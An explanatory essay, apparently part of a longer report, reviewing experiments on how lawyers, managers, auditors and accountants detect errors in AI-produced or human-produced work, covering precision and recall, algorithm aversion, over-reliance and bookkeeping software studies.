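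Reviewers working through an ordinary queue probably catch fewer errors than the baseline suggests. Participants in the inspection studies that *Thinking is Bad* covers looked at every word, statement or formula. A bookkeeper who posts a group of proposals with one click doesn't do that, so a low detection rate there may be due more to skipped items than to poor judgment. On the other hand, a bookkeeper can sometimes ring the client, which nobody in a spreadsheet experiment could do.

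### Precision, recall and F1

Because the share of errors found isn't enough to score a reviewer, researchers usually report two measures and then combine them.

Recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer flags. It is close to the detection rate, except that detection also requires the reviewer to put in the right correction. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that are real errors. The F1 score (or F-score) is their harmonic mean:

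F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a budget has 200 lines, of which 20 are wrong. A manager flags 12 lines, and 8 of them are real errors. Recall is 8/20, or 40%, and precision is 8/12, or 67%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.50. A manager who flags all 200 lines has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, which gives an F1 of 0.18. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a reviewer can't get a good score by flagging very few lines or nearly all of them.

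F1 excludes the correct lines that the reviewer left alone, which makes it a poor measure of whether review improves the books. The first manager wrongly flagged 4 of 180 correct lines, or 2.2%. If the budget had 2,000 lines and the same 20 errors, the same flags would include 4 of 1,980 correct lines, or 0.2%. F1 is 0.50 in both cases, but if the manager changed every flagged line, the rate of wrongful changes would be eleven times higher in the shorter budget.

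### Lawyers and language models on the same invoices

Companies that hire law firms check the bills against written rules. Typical rules forbid charging for clerical work or combining unrelated tasks in one entry. This is fairly close to financial classification, since the reviewer classifies each line as compliant or not.

*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) tested people and six general-purpose language models on the task. The test set had 50 invoices with 492 lines in total. Some were real bills with the names removed, and the rest were synthetic. The paper lists eleven human reviewers, and its percentages imply that each reviewed about 20 of the invoices.

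| | Invoice decisions | Line items (F-score) | Seconds per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced lawyers | 72% | 43% | 195 |
| Early-career lawyers | 70% | 40% | 258 |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 68% | 37% | 317 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 81% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 63% | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 52% | 6 |

The paper calls the invoice figures accuracy in some places and F-scores in others. Every model beat every group of people on both tasks. The models were from early 2025, so current ones might do even better.

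The right answers came from the consensus of a separate panel of nine experienced invoice reviewers. Whitehouse and colleagues describe the panel's agreement on which lines to dispute as high, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83, but alpha rises with the number of raters. By the standard formula, nine raters reach 0.83 with an average correlation between pairs of only about 0.35. The panellists agreed even less about why a line broke the rules, with a kappa of 0.33 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

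Some of the human reviewers' poor scores probably reflect disagreement among experts, since one expert working alone will often differ from the consensus of nine, even when paying full attention. The models' lead still matters, because the best model was closer to the panel's consensus than individual professionals were, which is useful in software that applies a company's written policy.

The size of the gap also depended on which question the reviewers answered. They first said whether each invoice broke the rules, and then whether they would dispute it in practice, given the client relationship and similar considerations. On average they changed their decision on 20% of invoices, and their agreement with the panel rose from 72% to 78%. Averaging the paper's figures for the four early-career lawyers gives 71% on the first question and 82% on the second, the same as the weakest model.

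There are other reasons to discount the comparison somewhat. The people had one pass and lacked the background to the legal matter that they would normally have, while the researchers refined each model's prompt through repeated testing. All five authors work for Onit, which sells software to corporate legal departments and so has a commercial interest in a result that favours AI. They tested other companies' general models and no specialised legal product.

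More importantly, the experiment compared people working alone with AI working alone. A company deciding whether to keep its human reviewers needs to know what happens when people check the AI's work, which the experiment didn't test. The best models were right on 46 of 50 invoices. With only four mistakes to correct, reviewers could make the results worse by wrongly changing a few correct answers, a danger that the pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues point to.

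### Managers reviewing drafts by "ALEX-3"

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check a document differently when they believe an AI produced it. Emma Wiles is at Boston University, and her three co-authors work for the research institute of the consultancy BCG. Their March 2026 draft is marked preliminary.

The participants were managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance who regularly review the kinds of documents used in the test. HR managers received five job descriptions and finance managers received five budget documents, all with planted errors. They had 20 minutes to flag as many errors as they could. Everyone within a field saw the same five documents, and only the order and the introduction differed.

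- The researchers told one group that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents.
- A second group read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- For the third group, the author was a human employee called Alex, with the same six months and the same place on the chart.

Of the 1,261 managers who filled in an initial survey, 857 came back for the experiment, and 813 of those passed an attention check. The researchers could score the reviews of 713.

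Across all managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers who believed they were reviewing an AI tool's draft found 41% of the errors, and those who believed a person wrote it found almost exactly the same share. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one. This is decent evidence against the idea that professionals automatically check less carefully when told that software did the work.

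However, only about three quarters of the managers in the AI tool group, and a similar share in the human employee group, could later say who had written the documents. If the rest didn't know, any true effect of the label would look smaller than it is.

The 41% is lower than the baseline from spreadsheet studies, but the label can't be the reason, because the human employee group scored the same. The 20-minute limit and the different documents are more likely explanations.

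The results differed for managers whose employers already list AI agents on their organisation charts. These managers made up 23% of those in the initial survey.

| | All managers | No AI agents on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, AI tool group | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Change with "AI employee" | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Recall, AI tool group | 41% | 42% | 37% |
| Change with "AI employee" | −0.4 points | +1.5 points | −7.1 points |
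| Asked for further review at a stake, AI tool group | 46% | 45% | 50% |
| Change with "AI employee" | +2.6 points | −3.1 points | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to self, AI tool group | 59% | 62% | 51% |
| Change with "AI employee" | −1.7 points | +0.5 points | −9.3 points |

In a document with 20 errors, a fall in recall from 37% to 30% means the manager finds six errors instead of seven or eight. The precision of their flags also fell, from 70% to about 62%. The human employee label caused no such decline in this subgroup, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the decline.

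Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only where it is believable. Managers whose employers have never treated software as a colleague may ignore it, while those who see AI agents on the organization chart every day may take it seriously and feel less responsible for the result. The managers' answers about accountability fit this explanation. They divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and their leadership. In firms with AI agents on the chart, the "AI employee" label led managers to assign about 9 fewer points to themselves and about 8 more to the AI.

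The subgroup result is uncertain. The comparison between the tool and the AI employee covers only about 110 people if managers with AI agents on the chart were as common among the scored reviews as in the survey. The gap in F1 effects between the two kinds of firm is narrowly significant at the 5% level, and the corresponding gap for the manager's own share of responsibility is significant only at the 10% level.

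The draft presents the organisation-chart split as its primary comparison between kinds of manager. The public registration of the trial, Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, doesn't mention it. The full analysis plan is not open to the public, so an outside reader can't confirm that the researchers chose this split before they saw the data. (The registration also dates the experiment to January 2026. The draft says January 2025, apparently by mistake.)

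The researchers also couldn't assign managers at random to firms with AI agents on the chart. Those firms were larger on average and more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues found that none of firm size, the technology industry or the manager's own daily use of AI produced the same pattern. These checks help rule out other explanations, but firms can differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

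### Asking someone else to check

The experiment also tested whether managers know when their review is inadequate. The researchers first asked managers whether they would like somebody else to review the documents as well, with no penalty for saying yes. In firms without AI agents on the chart, 98% of the AI tool group said yes. The researchers then changed the terms so that a manager who asked for another review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Under these terms, only 45% asked for another review.

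Most of the managers probably should have asked, since average recall was only about 41%. In the AI tool group, only 58% of decisions about whether to ask matched the manager's actual performance, which is little better than chance. Panko's students were similarly overconfident. People judge their own accuracy badly, which is a problem for firms that rely on reviewers to flag the items they are unsure about.

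Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, told Fortune that managers who asked for more review under the "AI employee" label were "passing the buck" and creating extra work for others (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). That may be a fair description of their motives, but the draft also reports that in firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, the label made managers' requests match their performance better, by about 17 percentage points. These managers had caught fewer errors, so they were right to ask for another review.

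The extra review will recover only part of what they missed, though, if the second reviewer tends to overlook the same errors.

### Job descriptions, budgets and ledger accounts

About half of the participants worked in HR, and the draft reports combined results for HR and finance. Job descriptions don't involve ledger accounts. Budgets are closer to bookkeeping because a budget line can be in the wrong cost category, but the draft doesn't report how many of its planted errors were of that kind. The effect among finance managers alone could be larger or smaller than the published one.

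The task also differed from a review queue, where a bookkeeper approves single entries, most of which are right. The managers read whole documents that contained many errors. They had to flag the errors but not supply the correct answers, and they had no confidence scores. The researchers planted the same errors for everyone, so the experiment can show how people react to the label but not whether real AI mistakes are harder to spot than human ones.

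The finding about responsibility carries over best, because it doesn't depend much on the type of document. The draft's example of an AI employee is a fictional agent that handles supplier invoices and maintains the general ledger. A firm that gives its bookkeeping software a name and a job title has some reason to worry that reviewers will feel less responsible for its entries, and naming a person who answers for them takes little effort. But the experiment can't show how often reviewers would catch misclassified payments. To measure that, a firm would have to plant wrong accounts among its own entries.

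### The 16% and the 18%

In this experiment, framing the AI as an employee reduced the number of errors managers found only in firms with AI agents on the org chart. Most people who have heard of the experiment have probably heard the result without that condition. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a notice about an article in Harvard Business Review, says that managers found 18% fewer errors under this framing, "according to a study of more than 1,200 managers". BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), a notice about coverage in the Wall Street Journal, repeats the figure. Neither notice mentions the condition, and Rogelberg's article in Fortune also presents the effect as general.

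Of the 1,200 people who took the initial survey, roughly a third never took part in the experiment, and the effect comes from a comparison of perhaps 110 people.

The draft's abstract says that the label reduced managers' "error catching by 16%". This is the relative fall in F1 (0.069 out of 0.44), which also depends on false alarms and so isn't a count of errors caught. Recall, the share of errors caught, fell by about 19% (7.1 points out of 37). BCG's 18% matches neither figure. It is closer to the fall in recall and may come from a slightly different version of the analysis, but BCG's notices don't explain the calculation.

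A revised version of the paper appeared in July 2026 with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the revision again reports a reduction of about 16%, but only for managers whose organisations list AI agents on their org charts. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives the same figure for the same group and adds that the differences across all managers were not statistically significant.

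In the March draft, managers' overall F1 scores on the human employee's documents and on the AI tool's differed by only about 0.001. Even these two more careful accounts therefore go too far in suggesting that managers gave the closest scrutiny to work they thought a person had done.

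## Experiments on auditors' use of AI advice

Auditors can give identical evidence much less weight when they believe it came from an AI system rather than a colleague. In other conditions, they rely too heavily on a computer tool. Most tasks in these experiments involve estimates, such as the losses a bank expects on its loans, rather than ledger accounts.

### A bank's loan losses

In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues tested whether auditors show algorithm aversion. The figures below come from an earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, and may differ slightly from the published ones.

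The participants were 170 audit seniors at the Big 4 (the four largest accounting firms), with about four years' experience on average. Each played the auditor in charge of a fictional bank's audit and had to judge its allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it may not recover in full. An allowance that is too low overstates profit. A comparison with independent loan grades from the audit firm's own specialist suggested that the allowance was $28 million too low. The bank's managers preferred to make no adjustment. Each participant then proposed an adjustment to the allowance.

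The researchers told some auditors that the specialist who graded the loans was the firm's internal valuation group, and told others that it was an AI system called Amadeus. All the auditors saw the same evidence and the same wording about the specialist's accuracy and reliability.

They also varied how the bank had updated the value of the property securing its loans. In one version, the bank applied market price indices to every loan in the same way, although it had left out the least favourable of the three indices the audit firm examined. In the other, it relied on the judgment of loan officers and credit analysts, who used various methods. The bank's final figures were the same in both versions.

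| Average proposed adjustment, $ million | Bank applied market data uniformly | Bank relied on staff judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | 19.8 | 22.1 |
| AI system | 11.2 | 19.9 |

An adjustment of zero means accepting the bank's figure, and one of 28 million means accepting the specialist's. When the bank had used the uniform method, auditors moved 71% of the way to the specialist's figure if the specialist was human, but only 40% if it was an AI. When the bank had relied on staff judgment, the difference between human and AI was small enough to be due to chance.

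The auditors discounted the AI's advice when the client's own method looked orderly, rather than distrusting the AI in every case. This is worrying because an orderly method can still be biased. For example, swapping a single price index would have changed the value of every property.

Auditors seem to have discounted the AI when they weighed its advice against the bank's evidence. They rated that evidence more highly when the bank's method was uniform, whether the specialist was human or AI, but the higher rating reduced their adjustments only when the opposing specialist was the AI. They agreed about equally that their firm considered the specialist credible (5.9 out of 7 for the humans and 5.6 for the AI), so auditors can evidently give a system less weight than a colleague even when they know their firm has approved it.

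The evidence that the discount depends on the client's method is weaker than the evidence for the 8.6 million dollar gap. The researchers left out 29 people who had misidentified the specialist or the bank's method. With all 199 included, that dependence is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16, even on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction). Also, only 4% of participants had ever worked with an AI system on an audit, and auditors who use one every week might react differently.

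### What a longer memo changes

If auditors discount AI because they can't see how it reached its answer, a fuller explanation should help. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested this with 98 audit managers and a fictional car insurer. The insurer had set aside $560 million for claims, but the audit firm's specialist, again either human or AI, estimated $588 million because it forecast more driving, and therefore more accidents, than management did.

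Half of the memos briefly described the specialist's method and assumptions. The other half contained the same text plus a section on the specific factors behind the driving forecast.

| Average proposed adjustment, $ million | Brief memo | Detailed memo |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | 19.2 | 15.7 |
| AI system | 12.8 | 16.7 |

Auditors again gave the AI's advice less weight than a human expert's when the memo was brief, but not when it was detailed. Commerford and Holman argue that auditors with little information trust human experts and doubt machines by default, and that a detailed memo lets them judge the evidence instead.

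The detailed memo didn't make auditors rely more on specialists overall, since the average of the two groups was about $16 million with either memo. Reliance on the AI rose by $3.9 million, while reliance on the human specialists fell by $3.5 million. Evidence of algorithm aversion therefore doesn't show whether auditors trust AI too little or human specialists too much. If the detailed memo produced the better judgments, nearly half of the original gap came from trusting human specialists too much.

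The evidence for these shifts is weak, though. Neither the rise nor the fall is significant at the 5% level. The main statistical test gives zero weight to both groups that read the detailed memo, so it effectively tests only the gap between the groups that read the brief one. A conventional test of whether the type of memo changed the gap gives p = 0.05, and only if it is one-tailed. It is reasonable to conclude that the label mattered when auditors had the brief memo, and that the detailed memo is a promising but unproven remedy.

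The way a firm described its AI's adaptability also affected how much people trusted and relied on the AI in research by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, according to the University of Illinois's business school (Gies Business, 2025).

### Auditors who feel weak in AI skills

More recent experiments suggest that some of the discount has little to do with the AI. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, summarise two experiments they published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*. They asked highly experienced auditors to rank their own professional skills. The auditors mostly put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom.

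Some auditors then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. Immediately afterwards, in a seemingly unrelated task, they judged the discount rate a client had used to value an asset. This rate converts future cash into its value today. An asset that pays 1 million dollars a year indefinitely is worth 10 million at a rate of 10% and 12.5 million at 8%, so a client that wants a high value has reason to argue for a low rate.

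In every case, a valuation specialist pointed out that the client's rate was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion stayed the same, and only their reliance on AI varied, from heavy to light. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted the advice more when the specialist had relied heavily on AI, and they thought the specialist less competent. The extra discount disappeared among auditors who had written about their strengths.

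This comparison can't show whether writing about weaknesses created the aversion or writing about strengths removed it. *Study* (Moone, 2026), a University of Illinois article, says the second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about what they saw on their way to work. Peecher and colleagues report that auditors who wrote about their strengths gave AI-heavy advice more weight than the neutral group did. The abstract of an earlier working paper, *Coping with changing skill requirements* (2025), likewise reports that auditors who had not affirmed their skills thought less of specialists who relied more on AI. This suggests that many experienced auditors are defensive about AI before anyone prompts them.

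The researchers recruited the auditors through firms in the Netherlands and ran the experiments in person, with pen and paper, which makes careless answers less likely. Moone quotes one of the researchers calling the effects "really strong". But neither article gives the number of participants or the size of the effects, so readers can't tell how much a writing exercise would change a typical audit judgment.

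Auditors might sensibly give less weight to AI-based work they can't evaluate, but this can't explain the difference between the groups, because a few minutes of writing doesn't change what anybody knows about AI. The remedy therefore works without giving auditors any information about the quality of the advice. The specialist was right to object in every version of the case. Auditors who felt more secure might also have accepted poor advice more readily, and a firm would want to know whether they would before using the exercise with reviewers.

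### A sophisticated tool and a partner's wishes

Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment that suggests auditors don't simply trust or distrust technology. In it, 84 external auditors assessed a client's goodwill, which is the part of the price of an acquired business that exceeds the value of its identifiable net assets. The company has to write goodwill down if the business unit has lost enough value.

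Management had concluded that no write-down was necessary. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in management's assumptions that overstated the unit's value. Some auditors learned that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, while others learned that the partner thought those audits had not been sceptical enough. The researchers also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

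When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors whose tool was described as "more sophisticated" gave more weight to evidence that supported the partner's preference. The same tool had no such effect when it was described more modestly. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description made no difference.

Neither simple trust nor distrust of sophisticated tools explains the results, since trust should have made the description matter whatever the partner wanted, and distrust should have made auditors more cautious. The researchers propose that auditors using a sophisticated tool expect a better evaluation from their supervisor for reaching the conclusion the client prefers, because the tool makes an answer they already had reasons to want seem more respectable. When the partner was worried about missed misstatements, the auditors' own fear of missing one outweighed any effect of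 the tool.

Auditors in the loan-loss case might have had a similar motive. Accepting the specialist's figure meant a dispute with the client, and they may have found it easier to set aside evidence from a machine than from a colleague. This is speculation, because nobody has tested the two cases together. Such a motive would explain why auditors discount technology in one case and rely on it in the other, since both responses move them towards the client's number.

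The goodwill experiment is small, with about 21 people in each of its four groups if the groups were equal. One of the researchers recruited participants through a professional network, and the analytics tool may not have used AI. But the experiment has an advantage over the others because all its planted errors inflated the unit's value, so auditors who moved towards the client's conclusion moved away from what the evidence supported.

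### Experience and over-reliance

Older experiments show more direct signs of over-reliance, mainly among beginners. *AI Use in Auditing*, by Seethamraju and Hecimovic, reviews several. In a 2011 experiment by Seow, novices who had to explore on their own identified more control weaknesses (gaps in the procedures meant to prevent errors) than those who relied on a system. Masselli and colleagues found in 2002 that inexperienced users in a tax compliance task made worse decisions when the software prompted them. In a related study by Noga and Arnold, experienced users considered the prompts without overreacting.

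Together with the Dutch experiments, these results suggest that beginners tend to accept too much advice and veterans too little. The comparison is loose because the older tools were decision aids that predate current AI, and because beginners and veterans faced different tasks. A firm choosing reviewers still has reason to expect different mistakes from trainees and partners. Training meant to increase trust in AI could improve partners' reviews but make trainees' worse.

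Working conditions outside the laboratory could also make auditors rely more on AI. Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, mostly audit partners and managers, and found that firms generally leave the use of AI tools optional but expect audit managers to explain why they haven't used one. In the loan-loss and insurance experiments, auditors could discount the AI without having to explain why.

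### Generative AI and the next task

The systems in these experiments produced a valuation or a loan grade, whereas generative AI can carry out a whole audit procedure and write up the conclusion, leaving the auditor to review the result. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on how this affects auditors. The paper is a registered report proposal, so it gives hypotheses and methods but no results.

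In the first planned experiment, junior auditors either complete a task on loan losses themselves or prompt a generative AI system to do it. They then take a test of reflective thinking and answer questions about their motivation at work. In the second experiment, more senior auditors do the same task in one of these two ways and then make a different audit judgment. Some first rank a list of reasons for finding work rewarding, an exercise that earlier studies have used to raise motivation.

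Holmstrom and Peters predict that handing a task over to AI reduces auditors' sense of choice and competence, and that auditors then show worse judgment on the next task. If so, a bookkeeper who has approved two hundred routine proposals might take less care with an unusual payment that follows. This mechanism is separate from trust in AI and the effort of checking its work. But the researchers deliberately chose a first task that the AI can complete without human intervention, so even a clear result wouldn't show how many of an AI's errors auditors find.

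Audit managers also review work that their staff produce with advanced tools. NC State's *Study* (2026) describes research co-authored by accounting professor Joe Brazel on how managers judge senior auditors who use data analytics, including AI. When seniors have a history of consulting technology specialists, managers question the work those seniors do without one. A reviewer who relies on the preparer's history may scrutinize the wrong files, just as one who relies on an AI label may discount good advice.

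### Reliance is not accuracy

The loan-loss experiment measures how far auditors moved towards the AI's figure. It can't measure their accuracy, because the case has no known correct allowance. If the bank's loans later showed that an adjustment of $28 million had been correct, the auditors who discounted the AI would have been $16.8 million too low on average, and those who heard from human specialists $8.2 million too low. If the correct adjustment had been $10 million, the first group would have been $1.2 million too high on average and the second $9.8 million too high. The two averages would have been equally far off if the correct adjustment had been about $15.5 million.

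Commerford and colleagues have grounds for calling the discount costly, since the bank had picked the indices that made its profit look better. Even without a right answer to compare against, the experiment shows that the auditors were inconsistent, because both groups saw identical evidence and the label shouldn't have changed its value. But the inconsistency alone doesn't show which group should change, or by how much.

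The distinction matters for improving review. An explanation, a reassuring exercise or a better-sounding tool may make reviewers override the AI less often. When that happens, the wrongful change rate (f) and the detection rate (d) usually both fall. The table uses invented rates to show how many errors remain in 1,000 classifications when a reviewer becomes more willing to accept the AI's proposals.

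| | Before: d = 60%, f = 6% | After: d = 40%, f = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong on 5% of items | 77 | 49 |
| AI wrong on 30% of items | 162 | 194 |

The same increase in reliance removes 28 errors when the AI is good and adds 32 when it is poor. A study that reports only that reviewers accepted more advice can't distinguish these outcomes. It would have to report d and f separately.

### From an adjustment to a category

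An auditor can move an estimate 40% of the way towards an AI's figure, but a bookkeeper must either classify a software invoice as an asset or not, so a change in reliance matters only if it changes the category chosen. If auditors in the loan-loss case had to pick one side, and picked whichever had more than half the weight, the average weights of 71% and 40% would lead to opposite decisions. When the bank relied on staff judgment, the weights were 79% and 71%, so the label would not have changed the decision. By analogy, labels and explanations probably have little effect on obvious items such as fuel, and more on the borderline ones where firms most want an expert's opinion.

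The default also differs between these experiments and bookkeeping. In the loan-loss and insurance cases, an auditor who discounts the AI's advice ends up nearer to the figure already in the accounts. In bookkeeping software, the AI's proposal stands unless somebody changes it, so a bookkeeper who thinks little of it still has to open the invoice, choose another account and perhaps defend the choice. These experiments are therefore not grounds for predicting that accountants will override the AI too often, and somebody who shows algorithm aversion in an audit experiment could still approve a queue of AI classifications without checking them.

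The loan-loss case involves classification, since the specialist's evidence consisted of loan grades. But the participants didn't regrade any loans, and the disagreement was about property values. If the participants had seen individual borrowers whose grades were known to be right or wrong, the researchers could have calculated a detection rate.

The finding most likely to apply to AI-assisted classification is that people rely on the label when they have little else to judge by. A line that reads "software asset, 94%" is even shorter than the brief memo in the insurance case. Showing the invoice text and past transactions behind a proposal would give reviewers something to evaluate. The auditor experiments do not establish whether it would also help them tell good proposals from bad ones more accurately.

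## Bookkeeping records and an experiment with accountants

*Human + AI in Accounting*, by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, is the research closest to the reviewer's task. They studied accountants who use AI to categorise real payments for small businesses, and added an experiment on the same task. Their results are fairly informative about when accountants intervene, but much less so about whether they were right to intervene.

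### One vendor's customers

Choi and Xie worked with a company that sells AI-based accounting software. They surveyed 277 accountants, analysed more than 200,000 transaction records from 79 small and mid-sized firms, and ran an experiment in which accountants categorised transactions with or without AI. According to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), which quotes an early version of the paper at length, nine of the 277 accountants surveyed in November 2024 and March 2025 worked for a partner firm, and almost all the others already used that firm's software.

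According to the same post, the detailed data on individual tasks came from accountants at the partner firm. If the findings about experience rest mainly on that group, they may describe the habits of a handful of people. A large number of records gives a precise picture of those people, but it can't show that other accountants behave the same way.

The researchers first registered the project with a stronger design, a randomised controlled trial in which chance would have decided who used the software (Choi and Xie, 2024, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*). The entry they updated in April 2025, *Human + AI in Accounting* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), relies on the vendor's field data and adds a separate experiment. One reason it gives for the experiment is that the accounting firms in the study had chosen to use AI.

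### Worries, clients and hours

MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that about a tenth of the surveyed accountants used AI daily and another tenth had never tried it. The most common worry was errors, cited by 62%. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, adds that 43% worried about data security and 37% about job stability. Nearly half nonetheless said that generative AI helped them meet deadlines more reliably and improve accuracy. The accuracy claim deserves less weight than the one about deadlines, because accountants know when they miss a deadline but may never learn of an error they approved.

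Accountants who used AI spent 8.5 percentage points less of their week on data entry, which the researchers put at about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week. Murray writes that these accountants spent "8.5% less time" on routine processing, but that would be a smaller reduction. For someone who spends 20 hours a week on it, 8.5% is 1.7 hours. The AI users also spent more time communicating with clients and on quality assurance, so at least some of the saved time seems to have gone into checking.

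But AI users also supported 55% more clients per week than non-users, and PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that they logged 21% more billable hours. If both figures describe the same accountants, AI users spent about 22% less billable time on each client than non-users did (1.21/1.55 = 0.78). Faster data entry may explain the whole difference, but AI users may also have had smaller clients or looked less closely at each client's books. These averages don't show which explanation is right, and only the last would mean that review was less careful.

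### Who intervenes when confidence is low

The vendor's software reads documents such as receipts, invoices and bank statements, then proposes a category for each transaction with a confidence score. Choi and Xie found that accountants intervened selectively, when the score was low. This is how a review queue is supposed to work, and it counts against the idea that accountants approve everything without looking.

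Experienced accountants did this more than junior ones. In a passage quoted by CFO Dive, the researchers write that less experienced accountants may rely on the AI when its confidence is low "or under-utilize the AI's suggestions". The trade press has mostly left out the second possibility and described juniors as accepting whatever the software proposes. A junior who ignores good proposals needs different advice from one who accepts bad ones, because more scepticism would make the first junior's decisions worse.

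It is also unclear why experience matters. MIT Sloan suggests that experienced accountants may be better at interpreting the scores. Junior accountants may also know less about the client, or feel less free to replace a proposal that a senior colleague will see later.

Senior and junior accountants also use the AI for different work. In the early version of the paper, an increase of one standard deviation in experience was associated with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less use for accruals, which are costs a company records before the bill arrives. Accruals usually need more judgment, so experienced accountants seem to do some of the harder work without AI, which leaves them with easier proposals to review. Part of their better performance with AI could come from this choice rather than from better reviewing.

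A second finding sounds as if it contradicts the first. For uncertain transactions where the AI suggests "diverging categories", MIT Sloan reports, accountants still tend to follow its suggestions. Both findings can be true. Suppose accountants replace 3% of high-confidence proposals and 30% of low-confidence ones. They are ten times as likely to intervene when the score is low, and they still accept 70% of the proposals the system is least sure about. (These rates are invented. The summaries from Stanford and MIT don't say how often accountants intervened at each level of confidence.)

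### Who was right

An intervention in the records shows that the accountant and the software disagreed, but not which of them had the right category. Suppose two accountants each review 100 low-confidence proposals, 40 of which are wrong, and each replace 40 of the 100, always choosing the right category when they replace a wrong one.

| | Accountant A | Accountant B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals replaced | 40 | 40 |
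| Wrong proposals corrected | 30 | 16 |
| Right proposals changed to wrong | 10 | 24 |
| Errors before review | 40 | 40 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 48 |

Accountant A halves the number of errors. Accountant B does no better than someone replacing proposals at random, and leaves more errors in the books than the software did. Both change the same share of the software's proposals, so they would look equally diligent in a vendor's log that records only the proposal, the score and the final category.

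More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. A lender can later see whether a borrower repaid, but no comparable event reveals that a payment was put in the wrong account. Later corrections to the ledger help a little, because a category that somebody changes back in June was probably wrong in March. But they leave out the errors nobody noticed, which are the ones a study of review most needs to count. A firm would need a blind re-check of a sample of both accepted and replaced proposals.

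### A more detailed ledger and a faster close

In the study, firms using AI had ledgers that were 12% more granular and closed their books 7.5 days sooner each month. Neither result measures whether classifications were correct, though both are often described as improvements in quality.

Granularity here is the number of accounts a firm uses to categorise its transactions. A firm using 50 accounts would go up to 56. Murray gives the example of a broad payroll category that AI helps to break down into bonuses, benefits and meals. This would help an owner see where the money goes, provided the transactions are classified correctly.

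But mistakes also raise the count. Suppose a firm pays the same software supplier every month and used to put each bill in "Software". If the AI now puts some of them in "Subscriptions" and others in "Office expenses", the firm may use two more accounts and have a ledger that is harder to compare from month to month. The vague guidance in Salt Lake County could have improved this measure too.

New accounts may be a particular concern, because the QuickBooks model that Dong and colleagues tested did much worse on categories new to the company. Choi and Xie's vendor may handle them better.

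Accountants close a month when they finish its books. In the early version of the paper, accountants took an average of 7.6 days beyond the first two weeks to close, and those who used AI closed 7.5 days sooner. In the blog post, this becomes a fall from 21.6 days to 14.1, or 35%. These figures are only approximate if the 7.6-day average includes the AI users.

Closing a week earlier is valuable to a small business that needs to know its cash position, but the books could be either more or less accurate as a result. Accountants finish sooner when they no longer type in bank lines, and also when they post a whole group of proposals with one click. An earlier close might help with the unexplained Amazon purchase, since the client is more likely to remember it after two weeks than after three. However, the bookkeeper might also close the month before the client has answered.

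Self-selection is also a problem, because firms chose whether to use the software. A well-organised firm is more likely to try new tools, and it probably kept detailed ledgers and closed its books early before it had them. Comparing the same firm before and after adoption would remove only some of this difference, because firms often buy accounting software when they hire staff or tidy up their accounts. The researchers' original plan to randomise would have dealt with this. But a randomised trial that measured only granularity and speed would have established that AI causes longer lists of accounts and earlier closes, without showing whether the entries were accurate.

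### What happened when chance decided

The experiment comes closer to measuring accuracy. According to its registration, researchers planned to recruit about 300 accountants. Fifty would use AI for tasks such as categorising transactions and reconciling accounts, 50 would do the tasks without it, and the other 200 would answer a survey. Access to the AI is assigned at random, so willingness to adopt new software can't explain a difference between the two groups doing the tasks.

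In the pilot, accountants with AI finished faster and categorised more accurately than those without it. In the later version of the study, Choi and Xie again report higher accuracy on average, but they warn that relying on AI recommendations they call "non-consensus" could increase accountants' risk of error.

The two findings are compatible, because most transactions are routine. Suppose that accountants working alone get 80% of 90 routine items right and 70% of 10 difficult ones, for a total of 79. With AI they get 90% of the routine items right but only 40% of the difficult ones, for a total of 85. Average accuracy has gone up by six points while performance on the difficult items, where the firm most needs an accountant, has dropped sharply. (These figures are invented too.)

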